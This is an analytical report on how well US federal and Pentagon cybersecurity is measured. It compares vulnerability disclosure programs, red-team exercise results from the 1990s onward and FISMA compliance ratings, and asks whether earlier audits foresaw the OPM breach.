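Contractors' computers hold much of what foreign intelligence services want from the Pentagon. DC3 and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency therefore ran a 12-month vulnerability disclosure pilot for contractors, which began with 14 companies and 141 internet-facing systems and grew to 41 companies and 348 systems. The Record reported that nearly 300 researchers submitted 1,015 reports, of which 401 were actionable. DC3's *DIB-VDP Pilot FAQ* told companies that nobody vetted the researchers, who only had to have a HackerOne account and follow the rules.

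The pilot became a permanent program, which DC3's *DIB-Vulnerability Disclosure Program* describes as voluntary, free and anonymous for the companies. It remains small. By April 2026 it had received 1,054 reports, including eight that month, according to DC3's *Myte Byte* (2026). This total evidently excludes the pilot, since the pilot's 1,015 reports and the 231 from 2025 add up to 1,246.

For 2025, DC3's *Defense Industrial Base Vulnerability Disclosure Program (DIB-VDP)* (2026) lists 128 actionable reports, 128 successful repairs and 29 unsuccessful attempts. It estimates that the program prevented losses of $2 million if companies would have caught the attacks early, or almost 50 times as much, $97.7 million, if each attack had become a full breach. Both figures are estimates rather than measured savings, because they assume that attackers would have exploited every flaw once a year,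 and many flaws never attract an attacker.

### Civilian agencies

In September 2020, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 20-01 required each civilian agency to publish a policy telling outsiders how to report flaws. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Platform Annual Report 2022* (2023) covers the shared platform CISA opened in July 2021, where agencies can receive and sort these reports. Through 2022, the platform had taken on 40 agency programs and received more than 1,330 unique, valid reports. Agencies had fixed about 85 percent of the reported flaws, according to CISA's *VDP Platform 2022 Annual Report Showcases Platform's Success*.

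That total is much smaller than the Pentagon's, but it doesn't show that civilian systems are safer. The platform had been open for only about 18 months, and CISA's figure excludes duplicates and invalid reports.

### What a rising count can mean

The number of vulnerability reports the Pentagon receives has gone up and down for reasons unrelated to the quality of its software. Melissa Vice, who led the disclosure program, told The Record that the center had handled about 300 reports a month before the pandemic, 900 to 1,200 in fiscal 2020, and 2,000 a month in fiscal 2021. She attributed the increase to lockdowns, which she said had left hackers at home with time to search.

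In January 2021 the department extended the program from public websites to every publicly accessible system, according to DC3's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program (VDP)*. Some of the rise in fiscal 2021 probably came from these newly included systems. But the monthly number later fell back to its earlier level while the wider scope remained, so scope can't be the whole explanation. Researchers may have lost interest, or they may have already found the easy flaws, which would be good news for the department. The totals alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

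The two pilots show how strongly the number of flaws found depends on effort. In Hack the Pentagon, 252 people reported flaws on five websites, about 50 people per site, and found 28 valid flaws per site in under four weeks. The contractor pilot had fewer than one researcher per system by the end, and the year's work produced about 1.2 actionable reports per system. The Pentagon's websites had far more people looking at them, with money on offer, and a site like defense.gov may be much larger than a typical system in the contractor pilot, so these figures don't mean that the websites were more than 20 times as insecure.

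Software that searches for flaws automatically could make the counts even harder to interpret. *Policy Pulse*, a newsletter on disclosure policy, warned in its July 18, 2026, issue that reports at "AI-scale" were overwhelming the people who maintain software. The Pentagon's totals showed no such surge by the end of April. They included about 315 new reports a month in 2026, down from about 380 a month in 2025.

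To measure whether its systems were becoming safer, the department would need to publish how many systems were in scope and how much each was searched. Even then, it would learn only about flaws visible from outside.

### Cost and coverage compared with a red team

| | Bug bounty | Disclosure program | Red-team assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who searches | Researchers recruited through a contractor, sometimes vetted | Anyone | An authorized team imitating a chosen adversary |
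| Systems | Those the owner selects | Publicly accessible ones | Those in the rules of engagement, often including internal networks |
| Where the search stops | At a valid flaw | At the least testing that proves the flaw | At the objective, or when time runs out |
| Test of the defenders | No | No | Yes, if they don't know about it |

A bounty is cheap for the number of flaws it finds. The Hack the Pentagon pilot cost $150,000, while DOT&E put the cost of the cyber assessment in a large military exercise at $400,000 to $800,000. But the pilot covered five websites, while the exercise tests whether a headquarters can keep working with an enemy in its network. Carter compared the pilot with a million-dollar outside audit, so his comparison doesn't show that a bounty is a cheaper substitute for a red team.

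A large group of outside researchers has some advantages over a red team. Its members bring different habits and specialties, and in a permanent program they keep looking after a red team's assessment would have ended. A red team that finds one good way in has little reason to look for others, whereas a bounty rewards researchers for each one they find.

The disclosure rules exclude most of what CISA's team did at the civilian agency in 2023. A researcher could have reported the unpatched web server that gave the team its first access, but could not have sent the phishing e-mail that gave it access to the Windows network, used the eight-year-old passwords on the shared drive, or stayed in the network for five months to see whether anyone noticed.

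A disclosure program does not guarantee that flaws get fixed. At the second infrastructure operator that CISA tested, a participant in such a program had already broken in through the outdated service, but CISA's team could still use the same flaw.

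## How often defenders noticed, responded and repaired

The fullest public count of how defenders reacted to test attacks covers 1992 to early 1996, when military sites reported about 1 percent of the attacks that succeeded. Since then, DOT&E has mostly described the results in words rather than numbers. It says defenders have become better at noticing red teams but are often too slow to stop them, and that commands usually do better when testers return.

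### From attack to repair

Suppose someone breaks into the invented depot's network. A full response takes six steps: a computer logs the activity, a person or program reads the record, someone recognizes it as an attack, someone reports it to people who can act, they contain the intruder, and the depot repairs the flaw that let the intruder in. If each step worked four times in five, independently of the others, the depot would complete all six in about one attack in four.

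When defenders fail at an early step, testers also can't learn how they would have handled the later ones. For example, if nobody notices a red team, testers can't measure how quickly the defenders would have contained it.

### The test attacks of the 1990s

In 1992 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) began attacking military computers over the internet to test how well their owners protected them. GAO's *Information Security* (1996) reported the results and gave an early warning that attackers had seized control of entire defense systems.

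| Stage | Number of attacks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Launched by DISA | 38,000 | – |
| Gained access | About 24,700 | 65% |
| Detected by the target organization | 988 | 4% |
| Reported to DISA | 267 | 27% |

The 267 reports amount to 1.1 percent of the 24,700 successful attacks, or about 1 in 93. GAO (1996) instead states that about 1 in 150 successful attacks drew an active defensive response. That is close to 267 out of all 38,000 attacks (1 in 142), so the calculation probably included the failed attacks by mistake.

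Elsewhere in the same report, GAO applies the 1 in 150 figure to attacks in general, while the abstract gives 1 in 500. The abstract's figure may come from real attacks. Military installations officially reported 559 attacks in 1995, out of as many as 250,000 that DISA estimated had occurred, or about 1 in 450. Because the three published versions disagree, the counts in the table are safer to quote.

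Most attacks went unreported because the sites did not detect them. If the sites had reported every attack they detected, the reporting rate would have risen only from 1 percent to 4 percent. Reporting is an imperfect measure of response, because a site could have shut out the attacker without telling DISA.

The low reporting rate is less surprising given that the department did not, at the time, require organizations to report attacks internally or give them guidance on how to respond. In an Air Force survey, 325 of 709 system administrators did not know the procedures for reporting vulnerabilities and incidents, and 377 of 706 said that security was a side duty. Yet the Air Force's own test attacks showed that it detected and reacted to intruders more successfully than the other services. Defense officials attributed this to its larger and more experienced emergency response team.

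### Why the 1 percent does not apply today

DISA tested installations at their own request, so some had several tests and others had none. By March 1996, it had assessed less than 1 percent of the Defense Department's systems. Sites that volunteered may have taken security more seriously than others, or they may have already suspected a problem, so it isn't clear whether the results look better or worse than they would have in a random sample.

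DISA's staff used techniques that anyone could find on the internet, against weaknesses that DISA had already described in alerts to the services. A site that had ignored those alerts was probably also bad at watching for intruders. The 4 percent figure covers only successful attacks, so it may reflect the worst-defended sites more than the department as a whole.

The defenses have also changed. When GAO wrote its report, the Army and Navy had just set up teams to respond to computer attacks, and the department's first joint command for network defense was more than two years away. Military networks now have sensors on individual machines and regional teams that support the local defenders. Nobody has published a repeat of DISA's count since these changes, so we can't tell from the old rate how much they helped.

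### Detection in exercises since 2010

DOT&E's annual chapters on the commands and services contain few detection rates, but they do allow a rough comparison over time.

| Fiscal year | Assessments | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21 exercises | "Remained poor", with early signs of improvement | Also poor |
| 2011 | 23 | Low rates | Red teams took large amounts of data in most assessments |
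| 2012 | 20 | Low rates | Staff sometimes mistook attacks for faults and did not report them |
| 2013 | 12 | Little evidence, because regional defenders were mostly absent | Little evidence, for the same reason |
| 2014 | 15 or 16 | Local defenders detected intrusions in over half | Often too slow |
| 2018 | More than 50 | Better over the four years to 2017 | Defenders needed to process incident reports faster and more accurately |
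| 2019 | Nearly 40 | Rarely fast | Rarely effective |
| 2023 | Nine commands and four services | Faster at several commands | Defenders stopped more attacks early, but red teams generally succeeded once inside |

In 2014, local defenders detected intrusions and began to respond in over half of the assessments, which is the closest figure to a rate. DOT&E gives totals of both 15 and 16 assessments for that year, so over half means at least eight of 15 or nine of 16.

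DISA's 4 percent from the 1990s is a share of individual attacks, while DOT&E's "over half" from 2014 is a share of whole assessments, in which a red team may do dozens of things that a defender could notice. The two figures therefore don't show that detection improved more than tenfold. If a team takes 20 such actions and the defenders have an independent 4 percent chance of noticing each one, they will notice at least one 56 percent of the time. Defenders no better than those in DISA's tests could, in principle, have produced the 2014 result.

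In practice, the chances of detection aren't independent, because a defender who misses a technique once will probably miss it again. The four-year analysis that found defenders improving at detection is better evidence of progress, although DOT&E published that conclusion without the supporting numbers.

The 2019 entry uses a stricter test than earlier ones, so its worse result may not mean that defenders got worse. DOT&E looked for rapid detection followed by an effective response and saw very few cases of both, which it said was consistent with earlier years. Four years later, it reported faster detection and response at several commands, but not all.

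### Where detection and response broke down

Defenders' problems often began with poor logging, because they need logs to reconstruct an intrusion. In fiscal 2011, DOT&E found that organizations had become worse at keeping and reviewing logs. The next year, most of the logs it examined did not meet the minimum requirements, according to DOT&E's *Information Assurance and Interoperability*.

Around 2010, the Defense Department was installing the Host-Based Security System, software that watches individual machines for signs of an attack. DOT&E saw preliminary evidence that it led to more detections. But in both 2011 and 2012, most of the installations that assessors examined had incorrect or ineffective settings. By fiscal 2013, DOT&E had found configuration errors that an intruder could use to get around the software, and defenders had difficulty using its tools to investigate alerts.

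Some staff saw the effects of an attack but did not realize what had caused them. In the 2012 exercises, red teams imitating more capable adversaries caused disruptions that participants mistook for maintenance problems, slow systems or part of the exercise. Participants ignored these events or did not report them, so the network's defenders and commanders did not know what was happening. In GAO's 2018 review, operators of a weapon system also misread the effects of an attack because they were used to crashes.

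The exercise may have made reporting worse than it would be in a real attack. Participants were supposed to check whether the red team had caused a problem, but they found the procedure slow and cumbersome and skipped it in several cases. In a real attack, nobody would need to ask the red team. But people in an exercise know that someone may be attacking them, which should make them more suspicious than usual.

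Defenders who recognized an attack could still fail to stop it. DOT&E reported that their actions in 2012 were often poorly suited to the more advanced threats and sometimes made the damage worse. In many of the 2014 assessments, defenders responded too slowly to stop an intermediate or advanced attacker from moving to another machine or gaining higher privileges.

Defenders at Transportation Command did much better in a 2014 exercise, Turbo Challenge 14. They quickly detected an intermediate-level red team and kept it from affecting missions on the command's network. DOT&E called this one of the few times a command had done so. The command enforced strong passwords, hardened its outward-facing servers, used automated scripts to review its logs consistently, and had an effective process for reporting and responding to incidents. It also had skilled defenders and security-conscious users,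 so a single exercise can't show which of these made the difference.

Reporting remained a problem long after the 1990s. GAO's *Information Security*, a later report on how the department responds to incidents, listed six areas of difficulty, including combining data from different sensors and intrusion detection systems. In fiscal 2018, defenders still needed to handle incident reports faster and more accurately. In 2023, DOT&E was still urging organizations to make sure they could report incidents reliably and share intelligence about threats. The commands' networks trust one another, so a command that does not report an intrusion may leave others open to the same attacker.

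### Detection times in tests and real intrusions

DOT&E's public reports seldom give detection times in hours or days. In fiscal 2019, it reported only that detection and recovery either did not happen or took too long to be useful in wartime, and that they took longer than an exercise or acquisition test lasts. This was partly because limits on the damage red teams could do left defenders with nothing large to recover from.

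The real intrusions that GAO described in 1996 give only a rough idea of how long attackers went unnoticed:

- In the spring of 1994, two hackers broke into Rome Laboratory, the Air Force's main center for command-and-control research, more than 150 times. The Air Force did not know about the attack for at least three days. The hackers controlled the laboratory's support systems for several days and used its network to reach NASA, another Air Force base and several contractors.
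- Between April 1990 and May 1991, hackers from the Netherlands got into computers at 34 defense sites. They altered the logs to remove traces of what they had done. GAO doesn't say how long they stayed at each site.
- At White Sands Missile Range, staff noticed an intruder's second and third visits to two unclassified computer systems. But someone removed the intruder's password-stealing program before investigators could identify who had installed it.

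An exercise of one or two weeks could show whether defenders would notice an attack like the one on Rome Laboratory within three days, but it could not distinguish defenders who would need 60 days to find an intruder from those who never would. CISA's five covert months inside a civilian agency were a better test of slow detection, but even then the team ended the covert phase before anyone had uncovered the whole operation.

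Figures on real intrusions have a different bias, because investigators can calculate dwell time only for intrusions that somebody discovers, and the longest ones may never be counted. A red team knows which of its own attacks the defenders missed, so the Pentagon's persistent cyber operations could produce unusually good data on detection times. But DOT&E's public accounts of these operations mostly describe the vulnerabilities the teams found.

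### Did anyone fix the flaws?

In 1996 the department did not require anyone to correct the weaknesses that testers found. DISA briefed each site after an assessment and typically worked out a plan with it, but some organizations took no action on known flaws or acted inconsistently.

Most of the flaws that assessors found in fiscal 2008 were basic, and qualified local staff could have fixed them, according to DOT&E. However, many organizations lacked some of the trained staff they needed. DOT&E tracked the flaws in a matrix that listed each one with a proposed remedy and the operational effect of leaving it unfixed. Assessors updated the matrix after every visit, as DOT&E's *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability (IOP) Evaluations* explains.

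DOT&E wrote to senior leaders about the most serious problems, and the leaders had to reply with plans to fix them. One such memo, written in 2010 about how military networks trusted one another, led to an extensive redesign of the recommended architecture. The department answered that memo the following year.

Organizations did not keep up with routine repairs. In fiscal 2012, DOT&E reported that they had become worse over two years at finding and fixing known vulnerabilities. In 2013, network scans found missing patches at about the same rate as before. GAO's 2018 review of weapons development described a program that had corrected only 1 of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment.

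The Pentagon's inspector general examined whether flaws were repaired in its 2020 audit of the red teams, a follow-up to a 2012 audit. It found that military organizations had not consistently fixed the flaws red teams reported. They also had not consistently listed the unfixed flaws in their formal corrective action plans, which made those flaws easier to lose track of.

DOT&E reported more encouraging results at commands where testers helped with the repairs and then retested. In fiscal 2014 it added a "fix" phase to its assessments, in which a team advised commands on the flaws and whom to ask for help. By 2019, its assessors were explaining how they had found and exploited each weakness, helping to develop a remedy, and returning to check that the same attack no longer worked, a process DOT&E calls "find-fix-verify". In the best published case, from fiscal 2018, the leaders of a major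 command told their superiors that the command might be less able to carry out its mission, and they made the repairs a top priority. The assessment team confirmed that the command had fixed every flaw within 60 days.

DOT&E wrote in 2023 that commands "almost always" improve between assessments. This is consistent with what the inspector general found, because a command that repaired 5 flaws out of 20 would improve while leaving 15 open. DOT&E's statement also covers only commands that it assessed again, which had help from its staff and expected another visit. An organization has less reason to act on a red team's report if the team never follows up.

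Readers could compare the two findings properly only if DOT&E published how many flaws it reported at each command, how many the command had fixed by the next assessment, and how long the repairs took. Speed matters because attackers also read about new vulnerabilities. DOT&E estimated in 2019 that attackers could develop working attacks for most of them within 30 days. It concluded that the department probably couldn't patch everything in time and should start with the flaws that threatened critical missions.

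### Why the same problems return

A finding can recur even if the department acted on the first report, because it may have fixed the flaw in one place without fixing its cause.

DOT&E reported in fiscal 2011 and 2012 that the Defense Department had no central way to patch commercial software such as Java and Adobe's file readers. The staff of each local network had to download, test and install the updates themselves. One office could remove a vulnerability from its own computers, but the next assessment team could still find it at another office.

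Password problems have been even more persistent, and patching does little to stop an intruder who logs in as a real user. Red teams found fewer default or badly chosen passwords in 2013, but default and stolen ones remained a main way into networks. In 2014, assessors found numerous violations of the password rules, and DOT&E concluded that the rules were too hard to follow, too hard to enforce, or both. By fiscal 2018, red teams preferred logging in with stolen credentials to exploiting software flaws, because they were less likely to get caught that way.

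A command that repairs its own network can still be exposed through someone else's. In one fiscal 2018 assessment, a red team broke into one command's network, and a second red team, playing the same adversary, used that access to attack another command.

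## Compliance ratings compared with test results

In fiscal 2022, 23 large civilian agencies ran 6,218 computer systems. Officials had formally approved 5,959 of them (about 96 percent) to operate, but only 318 (5 percent) had a red-team exercise. Most of what the government knows about its own security therefore comes from compliance checks. An agency can do well on these checks and still have weaknesses that an attacker could use. On detection, however, the inspectors' ratings and the red teams' findings largely agree.

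### How an agency gets a rating

A security control is a safeguard, such as a firewall, a backup or a rule about passwords. Agencies choose controls from a catalog that NIST publishes. The Pentagon's version of the process, the Risk Management Framework, has six steps. A system's owners categorize it, select controls, put them in place, assess them, get the system authorized and then monitor the controls. Civilian agencies generally follow a similar process.

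In the fifth step, a senior official issues an authorization to operate, which approves the system and explicitly accepts the remaining risk. At the invented depot, an official might authorize the ordering system knowing that the old label printers can't encrypt their traffic. An intruder may still be able to exploit that weakness in the authorized system.

For a FISMA rating, an agency's inspector general or an outside auditor scores its whole security program on a common set of metrics. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) develops the metrics with the inspectors general's council (CIGIE) and others. OMB and CIGIE's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) continued a multi-year cycle that began in fiscal 2022. The fiscal 2025 set had 20 core metrics and five supplemental ones in ten subject areas, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector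 General (2026).

GAO's *FISMA Implementation* describes the five maturity levels that the inspectors use. The examples in the table apply these levels to the review of system logs at the depot.

| Level | What it means | Log review at the invented depot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | No formal policy; staff react to events | Someone reads the logs after a crash |
| 2. Defined | A written policy that staff follow inconsistently | A procedure exists, but two of five offices ignore it |
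| 3. Consistently implemented | Staff follow the policy, but nobody measures its effect | Every office reviews its logs weekly |
| 4. Managed and measurable | The agency measures the effect and makes changes | Managers track how long staff take to notice a suspicious entry, and retrain slow offices |
| 5. Optimized | The practice is routine and changes with the threat | Staff regularly revise what they look for as attackers' methods change |

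OMB considers level 4 effective. An agency can reach that level by measuring its own procedures and acting on the results, without having withstood an attack.

### How many agencies are effective

OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) counts 8 of the 23 large civilian agencies, or 35 percent, as having an effective program. The number was unchanged from a year earlier and was the highest since at least fiscal 2017. The Pentagon is not included because it reports through a classified scorecard.

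CIGIE found that agencies' programs grew stronger between fiscal 2020 and 2023, MeriTalk reported, but the number rated effective among the 23 rose only from seven to eight. An agency that moves from level 2 to level 3 has improved but is usually still rated ineffective.

Some programs at level 3 pass, because inspectors general may rate a program effective below level 4 if they think the agency's circumstances justify it. In fiscal 2022, the EPA's program received level 3 for all five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), and its inspector general rated it effective. The Interior Department's program received level 3 for three functions and higher levels for the other two, but its inspector general rated it ineffective. GAO had recommended a more precise overall scale in March 2022 because such ratings are hard to compare. OMB disagreed, and its director wrote in December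 2023 that the office had no plans to change the scale.

For fiscal 2025, a security program counts as effective if its metrics average at least level 4, according to an audit of CIGIE's own security. Averaging makes ratings easier to compare, but good scores can offset a serious weakness. The EPA reached level 4 on 19 of 25 metrics that year and level 4 overall. In its summary, the EPA Office of Inspector General still reported deficiencies, including in data loss prevention, the measures that keep sensitive files from leaving the network. That weakness would matter much more than the average to an intruder trying to steal files.

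Low ratings can also have different causes. The Small Business Administration (SBA) fell below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas in fiscal 2025. Its auditors found that it had policies but did not follow them consistently, FedScoop reported. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped to level 2 in 2025, and GRIP's *Fed OIG downgrades CFPB cybersecurity assessment to second-lowest level* names lapsed authorizations and missing documentation as key factors. A lapsed authorization doesn't itself make a system easier to break into, but it may mean that nobody has reviewed the system's risks recently.

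### Inspections and scorecards in the military

The civilian rules apply to only some of the Pentagon's systems. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) does not apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to use it for those systems. The DoW Office of Inspector General still reviews the department's compliance with FISMA, and its *Management Advisory* (2026) contains recommendations from the fiscal 2025 review.

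The main change for weapons came in 2014, when the Pentagon adopted the Risk Management Framework. The department had required extensive controls on its networks for years, but only then began to apply them widely to weapons. GAO cites RAND, a research organization, and several program officials as saying that the controls were written with office computers in mind. Pentagon guidance allowed programs to adapt the controls but did not specify how.

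The department also inspects working sites. Its command cyber readiness inspections measured how closely a site followed security orders and configuration standards. In 2024 it replaced them with cyber operational readiness assessments, which focus on the weaknesses that attackers are most likely to use. This should make the results more relevant to an attack, but examining a site's defenses still doesn't show whether its staff would notice a hidden intruder, which a red team can test.

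In 2025 the Pentagon was working on another tool, "warfighter scorecards" for the weapons that combatant commands depend on. David McKeown, then performing the duties of the department's deputy chief information officer for cyber, explained the reason in Breaking Defense's *DoD working on cyber ‘warfighter scorecards’ for COCOMs’ weapons systems*. The department already analyzed weapons for weaknesses and published the results internally, but he didn't think the commands understood what those weaknesses meant for their missions.

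Under the plan, commands would test their weapons and send the results to McKeown's office and others for analysis. The commands would get back only the "red" areas, where the risk was high, and would then play war games in which they tried to complete the mission without the affected component. A scorecard used this way would be closer to DOT&E's mission tests than to a FISMA rating. But it would depend on the analysts finding the weakness first, and a command that saw only red areas could mistake an untested part for a safe one.

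### Officials who cited controls as proof

Many of the program officials GAO interviewed for its 2018 review of weapon systems believed their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment. Officials at one defense agency could not cite any test results and instead gave GAO a list of the controls they had put in place.

Other officials told GAO that controls are necessary but not sufficient, and that penetration tests indicate security better than compliance documents do. The test reports support this view. For example, one weapon's unencrypted traffic exposed an administrator's password, but an auditor with a checklist could still have recorded that limits on each user's account were in place.

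Repair records can mislead in the same way. Officials at the program that had corrected only 1 of 20 known flaws said they had identified a solution but that, for some reason, nobody had carried it out. They blamed contractor error. In another test, a team exploited ten vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified.

Test organizations and NSA also responded to the officials who complained that testers received too much information. They said that real attackers don't face testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra information helps testers imitate more capable attackers. Checking a list of controls doesn't measure how likely any attacker is to succeed.

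### Ratings and tests of the same agencies

Some inspectors general test their agencies' systems by attacking them, as well as rating them. The Interior Department's inspector general has tried to crack employees' passwords, break into wireless networks and take data from cloud systems. The inspector general for Health and Human Services has also used penetration tests. Comparing such a test with a rating of the same agency from the same period is fairer than comparing different agencies, and Interior is the best case for this comparison.

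In January 2023, the Department of the Interior's Office of Inspector General reported that employees' passwords were easy to crack, that the department lacked multi-factor authentication, and that neither its management practices nor its password rules were enough to prevent unauthorized access. Yet for fiscal 2022, which had ended about three months earlier, the office rated the department at level 4 for "protect", the function that includes control over who can log in.

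The overall rating of "not effective" gave readers good reason to worry, but the rating for the protect function would have misled them about passwords. That function also covers areas such as training and system configuration, and good work there may have raised its score.

The report also found fault with the password rules themselves. An auditor who checks whether employees follow a weak rule will pass many weak passwords, and better enforcement won't help. CISA's team saw a similar problem at the infrastructure operator that forced regular password changes, where one user changed only the last character. The Interior report made seven recommendations, and the inspectors general's public database still lists two as open.

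CISA's assessments of "high value assets", the systems that matter most to agencies or their adversaries, allow a broader comparison. Each combines a review of the system's design with a risk and vulnerability assessment, as described earlier. In fiscal 2023, CISA completed 37 of them and recorded 349 findings, an average of 9.4 per assessment. Poor patching was the most common problem, followed by software its maker no longer supported, and then by ways around the login, such as weak or reused administrator passwords.

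That same year, the 23 large civilian agencies averaged 87 out of 100, based on their own reports to OMB. OMB noted major gains in protection, a category that included patching. The two results are compatible, because an agency may patch most of its machines quickly but neglect an old system that holds its most valuable records. OMB doesn't name the agencies that CISA assessed, so readers can't match findings to scores. They also can't look up the rating of the agency where CISA's SILENTSHIELD team went undetected for five months, because CISA hasn't named that agency.

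The inspectors general's ratings for detection are close to what red teams found. Detection was the lowest-rated of the five functions in fiscal 2022, when only 6 of the 23 agencies reached level 4, compared with 15 for incident response. Five agencies, including the State Department and Veterans Affairs, were rated level 4 for response but level 2 for detection. Their staff may have handled reported incidents well, but they could not respond to intrusions nobody had noticed.

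### Why ratings and tests disagree

Auditors tend to judge controls one at a time, but an attacker can combine weaknesses that may each look minor, which NIST calls vulnerability chaining. At the SILENTSHIELD agency, the team used a backup file that any user could read, a crackable password and identical accounts on many servers to log in to much of the Solaris network. A moderate score in each of three subject areas would not have revealed that route.

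Auditors also test only a sample of systems and controls. The fiscal 2025 audit of CIGIE covered selected controls on one general support system. One system may be most of what a small organization has, but in a large department auditors could by chance choose well-run systems, while an attacker can search for the worst one.

Self-reporting adds another bias. OMB's 100-point scores use data from the agencies' chief information officers, who have an interest in looking good. In fiscal 2023, 12 of the 23 agencies scored in the 90s, but inspectors general rated only eight effective, so at least four agencies scored in the 90s with programs their own inspectors general considered ineffective. Some of the difference arises because the officers and the inspectors general answer different questions. Agencies now collect some of the data automatically, which leaves less room for error or optimism.

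Ninety-six percent of civilian agencies improved their OMB scores for detection in fiscal 2023, but inspectors general's ratings for detecting and analyzing incidents declined. OMB says its detection category measures agencies' progress in conducting penetration tests, red-team exercises and similar activities, so an agency could apparently raise its score by holding an exercise even if its defenders performed poorly.

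Finally, the evidence behind compliance ratings is often months old when it is published, and attackers can exploit a new flaw within weeks. Fiscal 2025 ended on September 30, 2025, but the SBA Office of Inspector General's *Report 26-10* (2026) on that year appeared in May 2026, and the EPA's in July. Red-team reports also go out of date, but they record what an attacker could do on a known date.

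### The case for compliance

Red teams can't replace compliance reviews, because they reach too few systems. They tested 318 in fiscal 2022, and at that rate testing all 6,218 systems once would take almost 20 years. Ten of the 23 agencies had no red team. An authorization process also requires an agency to list its systems and name someone responsible for each. Without that list, testers might not know that a forgotten server exists.

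Ordinary compliance work should catch many of the weaknesses that red teams exploited. At the SILENTSHIELD agency, these included a patch three months overdue and passwords unchanged for eight years. Finding them does not require a five-month covert exercise, and if the agency had fixed them beforehand, the team could have spent its time on harder routes.

Ratings also give Congress a yearly result for every large civilian agency on broadly similar questions, which the red-team record lacks. When an agency's security gets worse, its inspector general can identify the area and follow up. At the SBA, three areas got worse in fiscal 2025, including control over user accounts. The inspector general made 17 new recommendations and was still tracking 13 from four earlier evaluations. Audits can also warn of security problems before a breach, as they did at the Office of Personnel Management.

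One audit can also include both compliance ratings and penetration testing. For fiscal 2026, the inspector general of the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) included internal penetration testing in the FISMA audit and reported the vulnerabilities separately in a *Management Alert*. This lets an inspector general check a high rating against test results while the evidence for both is recent.

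## Whether earlier findings predicted the OPM and SolarWinds intrusions

In November 2013, auditors at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, reported that none of its systems required two-factor authentication with the government's identity cards. Less than six months later, an intruder logged in with a contractor's stolen credentials and went on to take the background-check files of about 21.5 million people. The auditors had identified the weakness before the intrusion, but eight other large agencies had made no more progress on fixing it, so nobody could have predicted from the finding alone that OPM would be the victim. The SolarWinds intrusion of 2020 was harder to foresee because the attackers came in through a supplier's software update.

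### What would count as a prediction

Auditors have repeatedly criticized almost every agency, so after a breach it is easy to find an audit that seems to have predicted it. A finding should count as a prediction only if it was reported before the intrusion, named the weakness the intruders used, and was less common among agencies they did not breach.

People tend to forget the last condition. Suppose intruders will breach 3 of 24 agencies next year. An official who knew nothing else would put each agency's risk at 12.5 percent. The table shows how much three hypothetical audit findings would improve that estimate.

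| Agencies with the finding | Later breaches among them | Risk with the finding | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 12.5% | – |
| 22 | 3 | 13.6% | 0 of 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 33.3% | 1 of 18, or 5.6% |

In the first row, the weakness could cause all three breaches, but auditors couldn't use it to predict which agencies would be breached, because all 24 have it. They would still be right to tell every agency to fix it.

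### The audits beside the intrusion

The main public investigation of the OPM breach is a 241-page report by the Republican staff of the House oversight committee. Krebs on Security (2016), a security news site, and Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) give the timeline of the breach. The audit history comes mostly from *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (2015), the testimony to Congress of OPM's assistant inspector general for audits.

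| Date | The intruders | The auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2007–2010 | – | Report missing security policies, then weak central management, then poor system authorizations |
| July 2012 | Gain access to the network | Drop authorizations as a concern in that fiscal year's audit |
| November 2013 | Still undetected | Report that no system requires two-factor authentication with identity cards |
| March 20, 2014 | The government's computer emergency team tells OPM that data is leaving its network | – |
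| May 7, 2014 | A second intruder logs in with a contractor's credentials | At work on the fiscal 2014 audit, from April to September |
| July–August 2014 | Second intruder takes the background-check files | Still at work |
| November 12, 2014 | Second intruder still undetected | Report that 11 of 47 systems lack a valid authorization |
| December 2014 | Take 4.2 million personnel records | – |
| March 26, 2015 | Begin taking 5.6 million people's fingerprints | – |
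| April 15, 2015 | OPM finds the first sign of the second intruder | – |

OPM knowingly left the first intruder in its network for two months to learn more. When the intruder got close to the background-check files, the agency expelled the intruder on May 27, 2014, in a planned operation it called the "Big Bang". By then the second intruder had been inside for almost three weeks, and stayed for months afterward.

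The fiscal 2014 audit overlapped with the theft of those files, but the auditors were not looking for intruders. Their report came out about three months after that theft, but before the theft of the personnel records and fingerprints.

### Warnings that matched the attackers' path

The earlier finding that best matches the OPM intrusions is in the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2013*. OPM did not yet require identity cards on any of its systems, although OMB had told agencies to require them on all systems by the start of fiscal 2012. The second intruder used the credentials of KeyPoint, a company that carried out background investigations for OPM. Dark Reading's *OPM Breach Two Waves of Attacks Likely Connected Congressional Probe Concludes* reports that an OPM security director told a congressional committee the attackers then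 moved through the network posing as a legitimate contractor.

The House staff claimed that two-factor authentication for remote log-ins would have "precluded continued access" and, less strongly, that it could have significantly delayed the breach or reduced the damage. The weaker claim is safer, because the intruder installed a backdoor after logging in and may no longer have needed the contractor's password. OPM adopted two-factor authentication for remote log-ins in early 2015. If the requirement was in place by late March, when the fingerprints were stolen, it did not prevent that theft.

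The figures on OPM's progress also seem to conflict. Esser testified that more than 95 percent of the agency's workstations required a card by the end of fiscal 2014. The House staff found that 99 percent of users needed only a password at the time of the breach. Timing may explain part of the difference, but OMB's *Annual Report to Congress* (2015) also puts the share of OPM users who had to use a card at 1 percent at the end of that fiscal year. OMB counted people with network accounts, while Esser counted workstations. Perhaps employees needed a card at an office computer but could still use a password elsewhere, which would leave open the kind of remote log-in the intruder used. In any case, none of OPM's 47 major applications required a card.

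The auditors were also right about weaknesses in OPM's monitoring, but their detailed warning came after the first theft. In November 2014 they reported that the tool OPM used to combine security alerts received data from only 80 percent of its major systems. OPM began logging traffic in and out of its main background-investigation system only in March 2014, after it learned of that theft, so nobody will ever know everything the attackers took in the preceding months. OPM did not notice the second intruder for 343 days.

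### Warnings that did not match

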